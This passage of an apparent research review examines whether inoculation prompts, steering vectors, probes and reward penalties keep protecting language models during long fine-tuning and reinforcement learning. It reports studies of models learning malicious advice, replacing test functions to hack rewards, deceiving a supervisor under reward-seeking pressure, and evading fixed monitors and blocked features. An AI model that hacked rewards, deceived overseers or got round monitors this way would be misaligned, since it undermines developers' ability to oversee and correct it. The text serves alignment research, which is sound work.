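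New linear probes could still detect both concepts after this training. Their AUC was 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. The frozen probes therefore failed because the activations had moved, not because the models had stopped representing the concepts.

A developer who uses preventative steering could likewise recompute the steering vector every few hundred steps to correct for rotation. But if the model has begun to absorb the trait, its supposedly trait-free answers may show the trait too, and subtracting the two averages would then give a weaker or different direction. Another option, based on Duan's alignment map, is to fit a map from the old activations to the new ones on ordinary prompts and pass the original vector through it. These studies test neither idea.

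### What would decide between overwriting and persistence

The evidence suggests that concepts usually remain in the model, but the directions that represent them move, sometimes during ordinary training that has little to do with the concept. A frozen vector can therefore become less effective over a long run even if the training does not work against it. This affects steering and probes more than prompts, because prompts do not rely on the old directions.

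Successfully refitting a probe after training shows that some direction in the activations separates two sets of texts, but it doesn't show that the model still uses the concept. The texts may also differ in wording. XSTest was designed to prevent this, yet a classifier that saw only the characters in its prompts still reached an AUC of 0.73. A new probe might therefore get some of its accuracy from differences in wording, even if training had damaged the concept.

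Measures of overall drift do not help much either. *The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) compared 23 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The average drift was 25% by one measure of change in the distances between texts and 13% by a widely used alternative. In a separate test on models that turn sentences into vectors, the general stability of these distances did not predict how well steering would work on real text, but how closely they matched the task's categories predicted it very well.

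The overwriting view, as it applies to inoculation, is about whether an instruction still calls up the concept. Researchers could measure this by comparing activations on the same task $x$ with and without the instruction $s$:

$$p_t = \frac{u_t \cdot \bigl(h_t(x, s) - h_t(x)\bigr)}{\lVert \Delta_t \rVert}$$

Here $u_t$ is the current direction of the trait, refitted on texts without the instruction. A $p_t$ of 0.8 means that the instruction moves the activations 80% of the way from trait-free text to text that shows the trait. If $p_t$ then fell to 0.1, the instruction would have lost most of this effect. Researchers would need to report the activations both with and without the instruction, because $p_t$ also falls if the model comes to show the trait without it.

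Together with steering tests, this measurement would separate cases that probes alone cannot:

| Original direction still steers | Refitted direction steers | Instruction activates refitted direction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The meaning persists |
| No | Yes | Yes | The encoding has drifted, but the meaning persists |
| Yes or no | Yes | No | Training has overwritten the instruction's meaning but not the concept |
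| No | No | No | The model has lost the concept or no longer uses it |

The probe results mostly suggest the second row, but none of these studies measured whether an instruction still activates the concept late in a long run. The decisive experiment would measure all three columns over two runs that change the weights by similar amounts, one trained on data that oppose the trait and one on unrelated data. If the instruction loses its effect in both runs, training overwrites meanings in general. If this happens only in the run that opposes the trait, the persistence view is right.

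## Do prompts and steering vectors keep protecting through a supervised run?

Studies of probes and refusal directions show how a concept's encoding changes, but not whether an intervention keeps working as training continues. The most direct evidence for supervised training comes from Grant and colleagues, who applied inoculation prompting and preventative steering to the same data and tracked both throughout training. The two methods ended with almost the same score but reached it in different ways.

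### One dataset, two defences

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 4,681 conversations in which an assistant gives malicious advice. In one, a user asks how to make someone more open to other perspectives, and the assistant recommends gaslighting and isolating that person. Training ran for three epochs in batches of 32, or about 440 steps.

For steering, Grant and colleagues added a frozen "evil" vector to the output of layer 20 of 28 at every token, with a strength of 2. For inoculation, they gave each example a prompt chosen at random from three differently worded requests for malice or cruelty. They then removed the vector or the prompts and asked the model 20 open-ended questions, ten times each. A judge model scored how evil each answer was on a scale from 0 to 100.

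Either method looks better at a higher strength, so Grant and colleagues matched the strengths by how much harmless learning each method blocked. They put all the training answers in capital letters and measured how much the model learned to write that way. The undefended model wrote 99.4% of its letters as capitals, compared with 54.8% with three prompts and 50.8% with a vector of strength 2. A single prompt and a much stronger vector each blocked nearly all of the evil, but also nearly all of the capitals.

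On the original data, training without a defense raised the evil score from 0 to 91.7. Steering limited it to 33.3 and prompts to 31.6. On a milder version of the data, the score was 34.3 without a defense, and both methods kept it at 2 or below.

The learning curves differ much more than the final scores. The evil score jumped early and then leveled off with steering, while with prompts it started low and rose gradually. A short test can therefore rank the methods wrongly. In separate one-epoch runs, the inoculated model scored 1.2 and the steered model 23.6. The learning rate in those runs fell to zero within the epoch, so their scores don't show exactly where the longer runs stood after one epoch.

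### The push along the trait direction

To explain the difference, Grant and colleagues looked at the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's activations, which shows how the activations would have to change to make the training answers more likely. They measured how well this change lines up with the evil direction $v$:

$$C = \cos\!\left(-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h},\; v\right)$$

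Training pushes the activations towards evil when $C$ is positive and away from it when $C$ is negative. Before any fine-tuning, $C$ averaged 0.0122 on the malicious data. This is small because the activations have thousands of dimensions and most of the gradient points in other directions. Adding the vector changed $C$ to −0.0214, which reversed the push. The inoculation prompts brought $C$ close to zero, at 0.0023, while with neutral instructions it was 0.0145.

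The reversal happens because the vector adds more evil than the training answers contain, so the model can fit them better by contributing less evil itself. A random vector of the same length also makes training push against it, but along a direction where there was no push to reverse, and the push towards evil remained.

The loss shows the same thing from another side. The original model's average loss on the malicious answers was 3.703 per token. The inoculation prompts lowered it to 3.358, since a request for cruelty makes cruel answers less surprising. The steering vector raised it to 3.968, about as much as a random vector did. This seems to contradict the idea that both methods work by explaining the trait away, but the loss and the gradient are linked. The vector adds $\epsilon v$ at every token, so the chain rule gives

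$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\epsilon} = \sum_t \nabla_{h_t}\mathcal{L} \cdot v$$

A stronger vector lowers the loss as long as the push is towards evil. The loss is lowest where the push changes sign, and rises beyond that point. Grant and colleagues found the minimum at a strength of about 0.75, and the sign of $C$ changed between 0.5 and 0.75. At a strength of 2, the vector is stronger than the data support, so the loss is higher and training pushes in the opposite direction. Stronger vectors protected better even as the loss rose, with the final evil score falling from 63.3 at a strength of 1 to 2.8 at a strength of 9.

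### How much the push explains

Grant and colleagues tested whether this push causes the model to learn the trait by editing the gradient directly during one epoch of training, at every layer and token. The table shows the resulting evil scores:

| Training on malicious data | Gradient unchanged | Push forced away from evil | Push forced towards evil | Push removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
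| Steering | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Three prompts | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |

The direction of the push clearly matters. Forcing it towards evil produced a score of 97.7 even on harmless data, while the same edits along a random direction had no such effect on undefended training. But these interventions are drastic. Forcing the push towards evil on the malicious data cut the undefended model's coherence score from 89.4 to 31.0, and forcing it the other way for three epochs left the model producing gibberish.

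The last column shows that the push along $v$ is only part of the explanation. Without it, an undefended model learned the trait almost as well, presumably through other directions. Steering lost some of its protection, but inoculation prompts lost none, so their protection does not depend on this one direction.

The size of the change in $C$ is also a poor guide to how well a method protects. Grant and colleagues repeated the measurement for other traits and models, again matching strengths where they could. On Llama-3.1-8B, the vector changed $C$ far more than the prompts did, but the evil score was 55.8 with steering and 0.9 with a single prompt. On data that taught Qwen2.5-7B to make things up, a strong vector reversed the push but lowered the score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

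### Why steering reaches a plateau

With the vector present, the push away from evil shrank during the run, as $C$ went from −0.0226 to −0.0040. The model's own activations moved away from the evil direction until they roughly offset the vector and then stayed there, which explains the plateau in the score. The decaying learning rate is probably not the cause, because the score levelled off early, while the rate was still high.

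The best evidence for a balance comes from models that already had the trait. Grant and colleagues took the undefended model, which had scored 91.7, and trained it on the malicious data again. Compared with further undefended training, steering lowered the score by 61.0 points and prompts lowered it by 0.7. Across a range of strengths, steering removed nearly as much of the existing trait as it had prevented in a fresh model, so the final score depended on the vector's strength and hardly at all on the model's starting score.

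Prompts have no such corrective effect. Once a model gives malicious answers by default, it already predicts the malicious data well, so a prompt can do little to make the data more predictable. Single prompts did somewhat better on a model with a milder version of the trait. They lowered its score by an average of 4.8 points relative to undefended training, while steering lowered it by 28.2.

This difference matters in a long run. If the weights pick up some of the trait early on, steering can remove it, but prompts mostly don't. Small amounts of the trait can therefore accumulate under inoculation even if the prompts work as well at step 400 as at step 1.

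However, the plateau lasts only while the vector is present. Grant and colleagues measured the steered model without the vector and found that the push towards evil grew from 0.0122 to 0.0308 over the run. If a developer removed the vector and continued training on the same data, the model might pick up the trait quickly, although Grant and colleagues did not test this.

### Eroding meaning or steady leakage

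The overwriting view predicts the gradual rise under inoculation, and the rise fits the remark by Wichers and colleagues that more epochs sometimes weaken the effect. But the rise would also happen if the prompts kept their meaning and explained only part of the trait, so that each batch taught the model a little of the rest.

The capitalized version of the data helps to separate these explanations, because Grant and colleagues tested several kinds of prompt on it after each epoch. The table gives each model's score as a share of the undefended model's score at the same point:

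| Prompts used in training | Evil, epoch 1 | Evil, epoch 3 | Capitals, epoch 1 | Capitals, epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One asking for evil | 0% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Three asking for evil | 9% | 35% | 9% | 51% |
| One asking for sycophancy | 6% | 55% | 3% | 53% |
| Three asking for capitals | 59% | 80% | 1% | 1% |
| Three random facts | 96% | 99% | 99% | 101% |

The undefended model's evil score was about 93 after both the first and third epochs. With three evil prompts, the score rose from about 8 to 33 over the same period, so the gap shrank from 85 points to 60. By this measure, about 71% of the initial protection remained.

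The three prompts asking for capitals blocked capitals as well after three epochs as after one, so prompts can evidently last through the same number of steps on the same answers. A request for capitals accounts for capital letters almost completely, whereas a request for cruelty doesn't specify what kind of cruelty or how much. Together, these points favour leakage over erosion as the explanation.

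The single evil prompt also lasted, although it appeared in every example, three times as often as each prompt in the bank of three. If training eroded the meaning of the prompts it used, this prompt should have failed first. But it also blocked the capitals, which it never mentioned, so part of its protection probably came from the model responding to the constant wording regardless of its meaning. That effect could hide a loss of meaning.

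Keeping the wording constant was not enough to make protection last. The sycophancy prompt never varied either, and after one epoch it seemed to work about as well as the evil prompts, but by the third epoch it had lost much of its effect. Testing only after the first epoch would have missed this decline. Each row comes from a single training run, so the exact figures may not repeat.

On the original data, the final evil score also rose with the number of prompts, from 1.7 with one to 31.6 with three and 75.7 with ten. Grant and colleagues suggest that this depends on consistency from step to step. The gradient at any one step does not explain it, because a bank's average push was similar to that of single prompts. Tan and colleagues trained the same model on answers in capitalized Spanish, with a single prompt that asked for Spanish. The probability of Spanish under a neutral prompt soon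 levelled off, while the probability of English capitals kept rising until such answers were very likely. According to Grant and colleagues, that recipe trains for one epoch, although at ten times their learning rate, so the curve may not show the effect of further passes.

The leaked trait also depended partly on the training context. Grant and colleagues trained and tested with the system prompt "You are an LLM chatbot." When they tested with Qwen's default system prompt instead, the inoculated model's score dropped from 31.6 to 1.2 and the steered model's from 33.3 to 4.8. The undefended model's score fell by only 6.7 points. A developer who tested only with the default prompt would have missed almost all of the leakage.

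Measurements of the push towards evil do not show whether the prompts kept their meaning. With the prompts present, $C$ moved from 0.0016 to −0.0047 over the inoculated run. The push might have returned if the prompts had lost their meaning, but it also disappears once a model has learned the trait, and it ended at −0.0041 in the undefended run.

### When training works around a fixed target

A steering vector stays fixed while the model changes, which is a problem in longer runs. The closest evidence comes from a related method in *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026). They used a sparse autoencoder to find a small set of features that control emergent misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping only those that produced misalignment when strengthened in the original model and reduced it when weakened in a misaligned one. They then fine-tuned the original model on bad advice, adding a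 penalty whenever one of these features moved further in the harmful direction than in a frozen copy of the model.

Across six kinds of training data, a strong penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average. The models still learned the narrow task almost as well, and incoherent answers rose by less than three percentage points. But when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for much longer, misalignment came back despite the penalty. Their evidence suggests that the model had begun to produce it through other features or layers. If so, the penalty failed because it didn't cover those features or layers, and the blocked features could still represent misalignment.

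Training can also weaken a vector's own effect, as Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues found in a realistic post-training pipeline. Ordinary training on pairs of better and worse answers made their models comply with more harmful requests. To counter this, they added a refusal vector while the model processed the better answers. After this training, the same vector was less effective at making the model refuse. A vector recomputed on the trained model was also less effective than the original had been before training, but the drop was smaller, so a change in the direction explains only part of the loss.

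They think the model learned to bypass the vector because the training data pushed it in the opposite direction. Steering worked better when they applied it to the rejected answers instead. Many of those were refusals, which the vector already partly accounted for, so the model had less to learn. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent benefit in this pipeline, and they left it out of the reported results.

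### What a longer run would have to measure

The curves from Grant and colleagues cover one trait, one 7-billion-parameter model and about 440 steps, with a learning rate that fell to zero. A longer test should hold the learning rate constant, because a decaying rate can flatten the curve by shrinking the updates. It should also use new examples instead of repeating the same answers.

To tell erosion from leakage, researchers could track how much the prompts lower the loss on malicious text that the model has not trained on. At the start of the runs described here, the average loss on the training answers was 3.358 with evil prompts and 3.831 with neutral ones, so the evil prompts made each token about 1.6 times as likely on average. If this gap closes because the loss under neutral prompts falls, the trait has leaked, whereas a rise in the loss under evil prompts would mean that those prompts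 have lost some of their meaning.

In a cleaner experiment, researchers would first train a model on harmless, unrelated data, saving checkpoints as they go, and then start the same inoculated run from each checkpoint. No trait can leak during the harmless training, so if the prompts protect later checkpoints less well, the harmless training has probably damaged the prompts' meaning.

### Side effects on refusal

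Tests of a longer run would also need to measure behaviour other than the target trait. Early tests of preventative steering mostly measured whether it preserved a model's abilities. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 new facts, which also made it more likely to invent answers. Steering during training returned the rate of invented answers to its original level, and the model still answered 79% of questions about the new facts correctly, compared with 93% without steering. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not fall.

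In November 2026, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked whether steering also changes how often a model refuses harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on data that taught either hallucination or sycophancy, and added the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. The table shows how often attacks from the HarmBench test succeeded without steering and at full strength:

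| Model | Hallucination data and vector | Sycophancy data and vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 48% → 48% |

The hallucination vector changed refusal much more than it changed hallucination, which stayed at 70% or above in all three models. Most of the drop in successful attacks came at strengths of 1.25 or less, where hallucination was still above 96%. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series of strengths, so a developer who checked only abilities would have missed the change in refusal.

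In this case the side effect made the models safer. Training on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusal, and Tang and colleagues think the vector may largely have counteracted this. The sycophancy results are less reassuring because they differ between safety tests. On Qwen2.5-14B, attack success on HarmBench did not change, but compliance with unsafe requests from XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. On Llama, attacks on HarmBench succeeded more often, while compliance on XSTest fell slightly. Each result comes from one training run without confidence intervals, so the smaller differences could be noise. The audit also tested only finished models, so it doesn't show whether these side effects appear early or build up during training.

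## Does the protection hold in reinforcement learning?

In supervised training, adding an instruction to the prompts leaves the training answers unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself, so the instruction affects both what the model tries and what it learns from an answer that earns reward. Prompting the model to hack makes each hack less surprising, but it also helps the model find hacks sooner.

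A model that hacks in 0.09% of its answers and writes 256 answers per step would produce a hack about once every four steps. If an inoculation prompt raised the rate to 5%, the model would produce about 13 hacks in the first step.

How much the model learns from a hack depends on the other answers to the same prompt. GRPO gives each answer $i$ an advantage, which sets how strongly the update reinforces it:

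$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If one answer in 16 is a hack and only it earns a reward of 1, its advantage is about 3.9. If eight of the 16 are hacks, each hack has an advantage of 1. If all 16 are hacks, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A prompt that made the model hack every time from the start would therefore leave nothing to reinforce. A prompt that works only some of the time produces many hacks along with failures, which lower the group's mean reward and so give the hacks a positive advantage.

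A prompt that elicits hacking only some of the time protects less in reinforcement learning than in supervised training. Wichers and colleagues theorize that the model learns the gap between the hacking rate the prompt produces at first and the rate that training pushes it toward. If 40% of the answers in a supervised dataset are hacks, a prompt that starts at 30% leaves 10 points to learn. In reinforcement learning, the hacking rate keeps rising as long as hacks earn more reward than honest attempts. If it approaches 100%, the same prompt leaves nearly 70 points to learn.

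### Traits that spread without being rewarded

A trait can also spread because it happens to accompany rewarded answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average value of a trait changes between generations. Let $s_t(x,a)$ be the amount of the trait in answer $a$ to prompt $x$ at step $t$, and let $T_t$ be its average over the model's answers. Let $\omega_t(x,a)$ be the factor by which an update multiplies the probability of that answer. Then

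$$\Delta T_t = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(\omega_t, s_t)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\omega_t\,\Delta s_t]}_{\text{transmission}}$$

Selection measures whether answers with the trait became more likely, and transmission whether the same answer now gets a different trait score.

Suppose a model gives a flattering answer to a maths question 20% of the time ($s = 1$) and a plain one 80% of the time ($s = 0$). The flattering answer happens to be correct more often, so an update raises its probability to 25%. Then $\omega$ is $0.25/0.20 = 1.25$ for the flattering answer and $0.75/0.80 \approx 0.94$ for the plain one. The average of $\omega s$ is 0.25, the average of $\omega$ is 1 and the average of $s$ is 0.20, so the selection term is $0.25 - 0.20 = 0.05$. Flattery has risen by 5 percentage points even though the grader checked only the maths. Ten updates that each shifted the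 odds by the same factor would raise it from 20% to about 82%.

Transmission is zero for any trait that researchers score from text, because the score doesn't depend on which checkpoint wrote the text. Transmission matters for traits scored from activations, where representation drift can hide a trait's spread. Suppose a probe scored the flattering answer 1 before the update and 0.8 afterwards, because the model's encoding of flattery had rotated. The transmission term is then $0.25 \times (-0.2) = -0.05$. This cancels the selection term, so the probe's average reading stays at 0.20 even though flattery has become more common.

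Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which they trained for 100 updates on multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the final models followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. When the hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, or were absent, the final models showed almost no tendency to follow wrong hints. The equation's estimate of the total change was within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means always following the hint. Copying a hint that is usually right is a good way for a weak model to earn reward, so "hitchhiking" may not be the right name for this result.

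They also followed 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model through 20 training steps on word problems. The predicted and measured changes correlated at 0.98. However, they trained only the layers above the one they measured, which forced the transmission term to zero, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when an encoding moves.

The close match is also less impressive than it sounds, because the equation is exact by definition and calculating $\omega$ requires the model from after the update. The experiments mainly show that a modest sample of answers is enough to estimate the terms. Soubki and colleagues present the equation as a way to account for changes between checkpoints, not to forecast them.

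The hacking rate on neutral prompts, which lack the inoculation instruction, is a useful measure of whether inoculation lasts. Each update on prompts with the instruction also shifts the model's answers to neutral prompts. If each update raises the neutral rate by 0.05 percentage points, the rate rises by 10 points in 200 updates and by 50 points in 1,000, even if the instruction's meaning to the model stays the same. The increase per update may not be constant, though. The internal features levelled off after three to five steps, while accuracy on the training problems kept improving.

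### A benchmark with large differences between runs

*Steering RL Training* (ariaw, Engels and Nanda, 2025) tests inoculation against a hack the model discovers by itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems for 200 steps. Each prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the solution. A deliberate flaw in the environment let the model replace the real tests by writing its own function with that name.

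Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. In every undefended run, the model found the flaw within about 80 to 100 steps. In the final evaluation, these models hacked on 79% of the problems. They solved another 14% correctly but also replaced the tests. The evaluation used other names for the function, so the models had not simply learned to write one particular name.

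The inoculation prompts ranged from vague to explicit. One told the model that its only aim was to pass the tests. Another asked it to exploit any loophole so that the developers could find weaknesses in the environment. A further instruction explained the flaw. The researchers ran each version with three random seeds and removed the prompt for the evaluation. Some models then rarely hacked, while others had learned the hack almost completely. Combining the vague prompt with the explanation of the flaw gave the best protection but also reduced coding performance the most. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a later version of the work, adds a medical environment that partly rewards sycophancy and again reports problematic variation between runs.

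These failures could occur even if the prompts kept their meaning. Suppose a prompt makes the untrained model replace the tests 20% of the time, and training raises this rate to 93%. If nearly all of the increase carries over to neutral prompts, as Wichers and colleagues found in supervised runs, the neutral rate would rise by about 73 points. The prompt would have failed because it elicited too little test replacement before training.

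The differences between seeds also count against a simple version of the overwriting view. If 200 steps reliably erased a prompt's meaning, every run with that prompt should have failed. Chance differences in when the model finds the hack could explain some of the variation. A model that finds it at step 40 has 160 steps left to learn the habit, while one that finds it at step 120 has 80. One run with the vague prompt never found the hack, so its low hacking rate is not evidence of protection. Longer runs have not settled the matter, since ordinary inoculation also failed in at least one of the 2,000-step runs in the study of learned neologisms.

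The benchmark also includes a small but clear example of a trait growing because training rewarded a related behaviour. In some runs, a monitor with perfect information removed every successful hack before the update, but hacking still gradually rose to 0.9%. Correct solutions that also replaced the tests stayed in the training data and earned reward, so the model kept replacing tests more often. Penalising the hacks instead of removing them kept the rate at about zero.

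### Hacking and broader misalignment

Inoculation can have the more limited aim of letting the model hack in training but keeping it from becoming malicious elsewhere. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) describes models that learned to hack the company's coding environments and then behaved badly on unrelated tests. Inoculation limited this spread even though the hacking continued. As *Steering RL Training* points out, Anthropic did not examine how much hacking remained after the prompt was removed, so the success Anthropic reported doesn't contradict the benchmark's mixed results.

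A prompt can succeed at one aim and fail at the other because the two have different requirements. To keep hacking from spreading, the prompt has to make hacks likely from the start. To prevent broader misalignment, it may only have to make the hacks look innocent. This second effect may also not have to last as long, because most of the learning about hacks happens while their rate is rising. Once nearly every answer in a group contains a hack, the advantages shrink towards zero, so a later change in the prompt's meaning would matter less.

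In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), working at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with open models. They trained Olmo-7B once with each of six system prompts, some encouraging hacking and others discouraging it. The model learned to hack under all six, and learned fastest when asked to. The prompts' effect on broader misalignment was less clear than in Anthropic's results. Runs with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of misalignment on two tests, which measured whether the model would disrupt a monitor or frame a colleague.

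There was little misalignment to prevent in this setting. Golechha and colleagues report a highest overall misalignment score of 8.6% for their prompted runs, and most of the others they list were between 4% and 7%. The inoculation runs also used a KL penalty, and later comparisons suggested that misalignment would have been higher without it.

In several of their longer runs, the model learned to hack, collapsed until it earned almost no reward, and then learned to hack again more robustly. Measuring durability at a single checkpoint can therefore be misleading. Someone testing the model during the collapse would have found little hacking and might have credited the intervention.

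### Sampling in one context and updating in another

Because the prompt affects both exploration and learning, a developer might want a different prompt for each. Azarbal and colleagues proposed this in October 2025 and called it *recontextualization*. The model writes its answers under one prompt, and the update treats them as answers to another. For example, the sampling prompt might forbid hacking while the update prompt allows it. Suppose the model would hack 2% of the time under the first prompt and 60% under the second. Few hacks would get into the training data, and the update would reinforce those few under a prompt that already makes hacking likely.

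This method works only if the model keeps interpreting both prompts as intended. If the sampling prompt stops discouraging hacks, the developer will see more hacks in the samples. But the model never answers under the update prompt during training, so a change in how it interprets that prompt could go unnoticed unless the developer samples under it separately every few hundred steps. If the two prompts came to produce the same behaviour, the method would protect no better than ordinary training.

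*VSPO* makes a similar split with a steering vector. The model writes answers at several steering strengths, such as −0.3, 0 and 0.3, and the update trains the unsteered model on them. The reward for an answer is

$$r = r_0 + \alpha\beta$$

where $r_0$ is the reward for the task, $\beta$ is the steering strength and $\alpha$ sets how much the developer values the trait. The researchers computed each vector once, from 200 pairs of contrasting answers, and used it throughout training. They report better control than other methods over four behaviours, including how confident and how wordy the answers were. Fixed vectors therefore remained useful for at least part of those runs.

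The design would be vulnerable to drift in a longer run, because the extra reward depends on the strength of the vector, not on the answer itself. With $\alpha = 1$, an answer written at a strength of 0.3 earns 0.6 more than an equally good one written at −0.3, even if the vector no longer changes the trait. The model would then be rewarded for whatever else the vector does. Scoring a sample of the answers directly for the trait would show whether this had happened.

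### Concept directions inside the reward

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) provides the best evidence in this setting that a concept's direction can survive while behaviour changes completely. Wu and Tang let two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, rewrite the tests for programming problems during 200 steps of reinforcement learning. At first the models often replaced the tests with new ones that their own code failed. From about step 10 they went back to honest attempts but solved few problems. After about step 25 they began replacing the tests with print statements, which always pass. By the end, Phi-4-mini hacked the tests 99.9% of the time.

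Wu and Tang computed directions for taking shortcuts, deceiving, and being aware of evaluation from pairs of sentences unrelated to programming, then recomputed them on models trained with and without access to the tests. All the new directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the originals, a rotation of at most about 8 degrees. That is much less than Tsatsos found after large-scale supervised training, and it fits Du and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning changes internal features only slightly. But because Wu and Tang used general sentences, the model could still have changed how it represents shortcuts while writing code.

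They then used the original shortcut direction in two ways. One was to remove it from the activations while the model wrote its answers. The other was to leave the answers alone and lower the reward of those that scored high on the direction. For comparison, they also had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge each answer and penalised the ones it flagged. The hacking rates come from a test where the models could still rewrite the tests, and the share of problems solved comes from one where they could not:

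| Method during training | Hacking, Phi-4-mini | Hacking, Llama-3.2-3B | Problems solved, Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 78.9% | 1.2% |
| Remove the direction while answering | 72.3% | 53.4% | 6.1% |
| Penalty from a judge model | 31.6% | 23.6% | 8.1% |
| Lower the reward using the direction | 24.9% | 15.1% | 12.0% |

The best version of the reward method uses $z$, the number of standard deviations by which an answer's shortcut score exceeds the average for its group. For answers above the average, the new reward is

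$$r' = r\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{1 + e^{-z}}\right)$$

A successful hack normally earns a reward of 3.5. With $\alpha = 1$ and $z = 1$, it still earns about 0.9, but with $\alpha = 2$, which Wu and Tang used in their main experiments, it earns −1.6. This penalty probably explains why the hacking rate fell from 84.0% at $\alpha = 1$ to 24.9% at $\alpha = 2$.

Wu and Tang argue that removing the direction works less well because the model can learn to hack without it. Any hack the model still writes earns the full reward. In a longer run, such hacks would have more time to become dominant, even if the direction kept its meaning. Wu and Tang did not test preventative steering, which might give different results because it adds the unwanted direction during training instead of removing it. The judge's penalty came close to the best result without using the model's activations, so much of the benefit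 probably comes from changing the reward.

A fixed direction in the reward can also lose accuracy if the model learns to avoid it. In *Steering RL Training*, a probe fitted to the original model's activations kept hacking at 0% when the researchers used it as a penalty, even though it was right only about 80% of the time during training. But in the monitored runs where hacking broke out, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points between the first ten steps and the last ten. These runs were few, and some used a judge model that reads only the text. In one run, the answers became much longer, and the judge was worse at spotting hacks in long answers. A monitor can therefore fail because the model's answers have changed, even if the model's internal concepts are the same.

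### A production run in which the grader gained influence

These experiments last a few hundred steps on small models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead examined checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was doing what its developers intended or what it expected the grader to reward, which usually look the same.

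To separate the two, they fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The models then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that they needed for a coding task. The table shows how often they broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
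|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested four checkpoints using harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. The grader's influence rose during the run, while the results of conflicts between users, leadership and European law changed much less. This difference makes it unlikely that the later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents.

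Descriptions of the grader had more effect late in the run, whereas the overwriting view would predict that descriptions in ordinary language lose their effect by then. In one transcript that the researchers selected, the late checkpoint called its own plan "explicit deception" and carried it out anyway, so it could still apply the concept of deception correctly. An instruction or persona that relies on honesty could weaken in the same way, even if what "honest" means to the model does not change.

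Inoculation could also become less effective as a model pays more attention to the grader. Early in a run, the model may hack mainly because the prompt asks it to. If it later hacks because it expects a reward, it has the same reason to hack under a neutral prompt. The protection would then disappear, even though the model might still understand the inoculation prompt.

The evidence comes from a single run. Højmark and colleagues implanted the beliefs by fine-tuning, so they did not measure how the checkpoints respond to an instruction in a prompt. They say that much more reinforcement learning could reshape a model's concepts until documents in ordinary language no longer match them, but they see their results as some evidence that the match has held so far. They also cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5, in which the internal difference between tasks that were easy to hack and those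 that were hard to hack grew during training. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward.

### Why varied training may favour general strategies

A strategy that works in many environments receives more reinforcement than a trick that works in one. If 1,000 updates are spread evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in a single environment gets at most 10 chances for reinforcement, while reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader wants, may get 1,000. If each reinforcement multiplies the odds of a strategy by 1.02, the odds of the trick rise by about 22%, and those of reward-seeking rise by a factor of about 400 million. Real gains would stop long before that, since a strategy cannot be used more than 100% of the time, but even a very rare habit could become common. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion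 from a more careful toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to dominate.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) presents a broader theory of which traits spread. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it on several models and training set-ups. Repeating these measurements during a long run could show whether training has begun to favour a trait that an inoculation prompt is meant to suppress.

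If varied training favours reward-seeking, the range of tasks in a run may matter more for inoculation than the run's length. An instruction to replace a test function explains that hack, but not a general habit of pursuing reward. The habit could spread to neutral prompts even if the instruction kept its meaning and still worked on the hack it names. A long, varied run may therefore need an instruction to seek reward in general.

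## Does later fine-tuning undo steering edits and safety training?

Training rarely stops once a developer has shaped a model's behaviour. The developer may add skills later, and anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it on their own data. If the persistence view is right, an intervention should lose its effect where the new data or reward pushes against it and keep its effect elsewhere.

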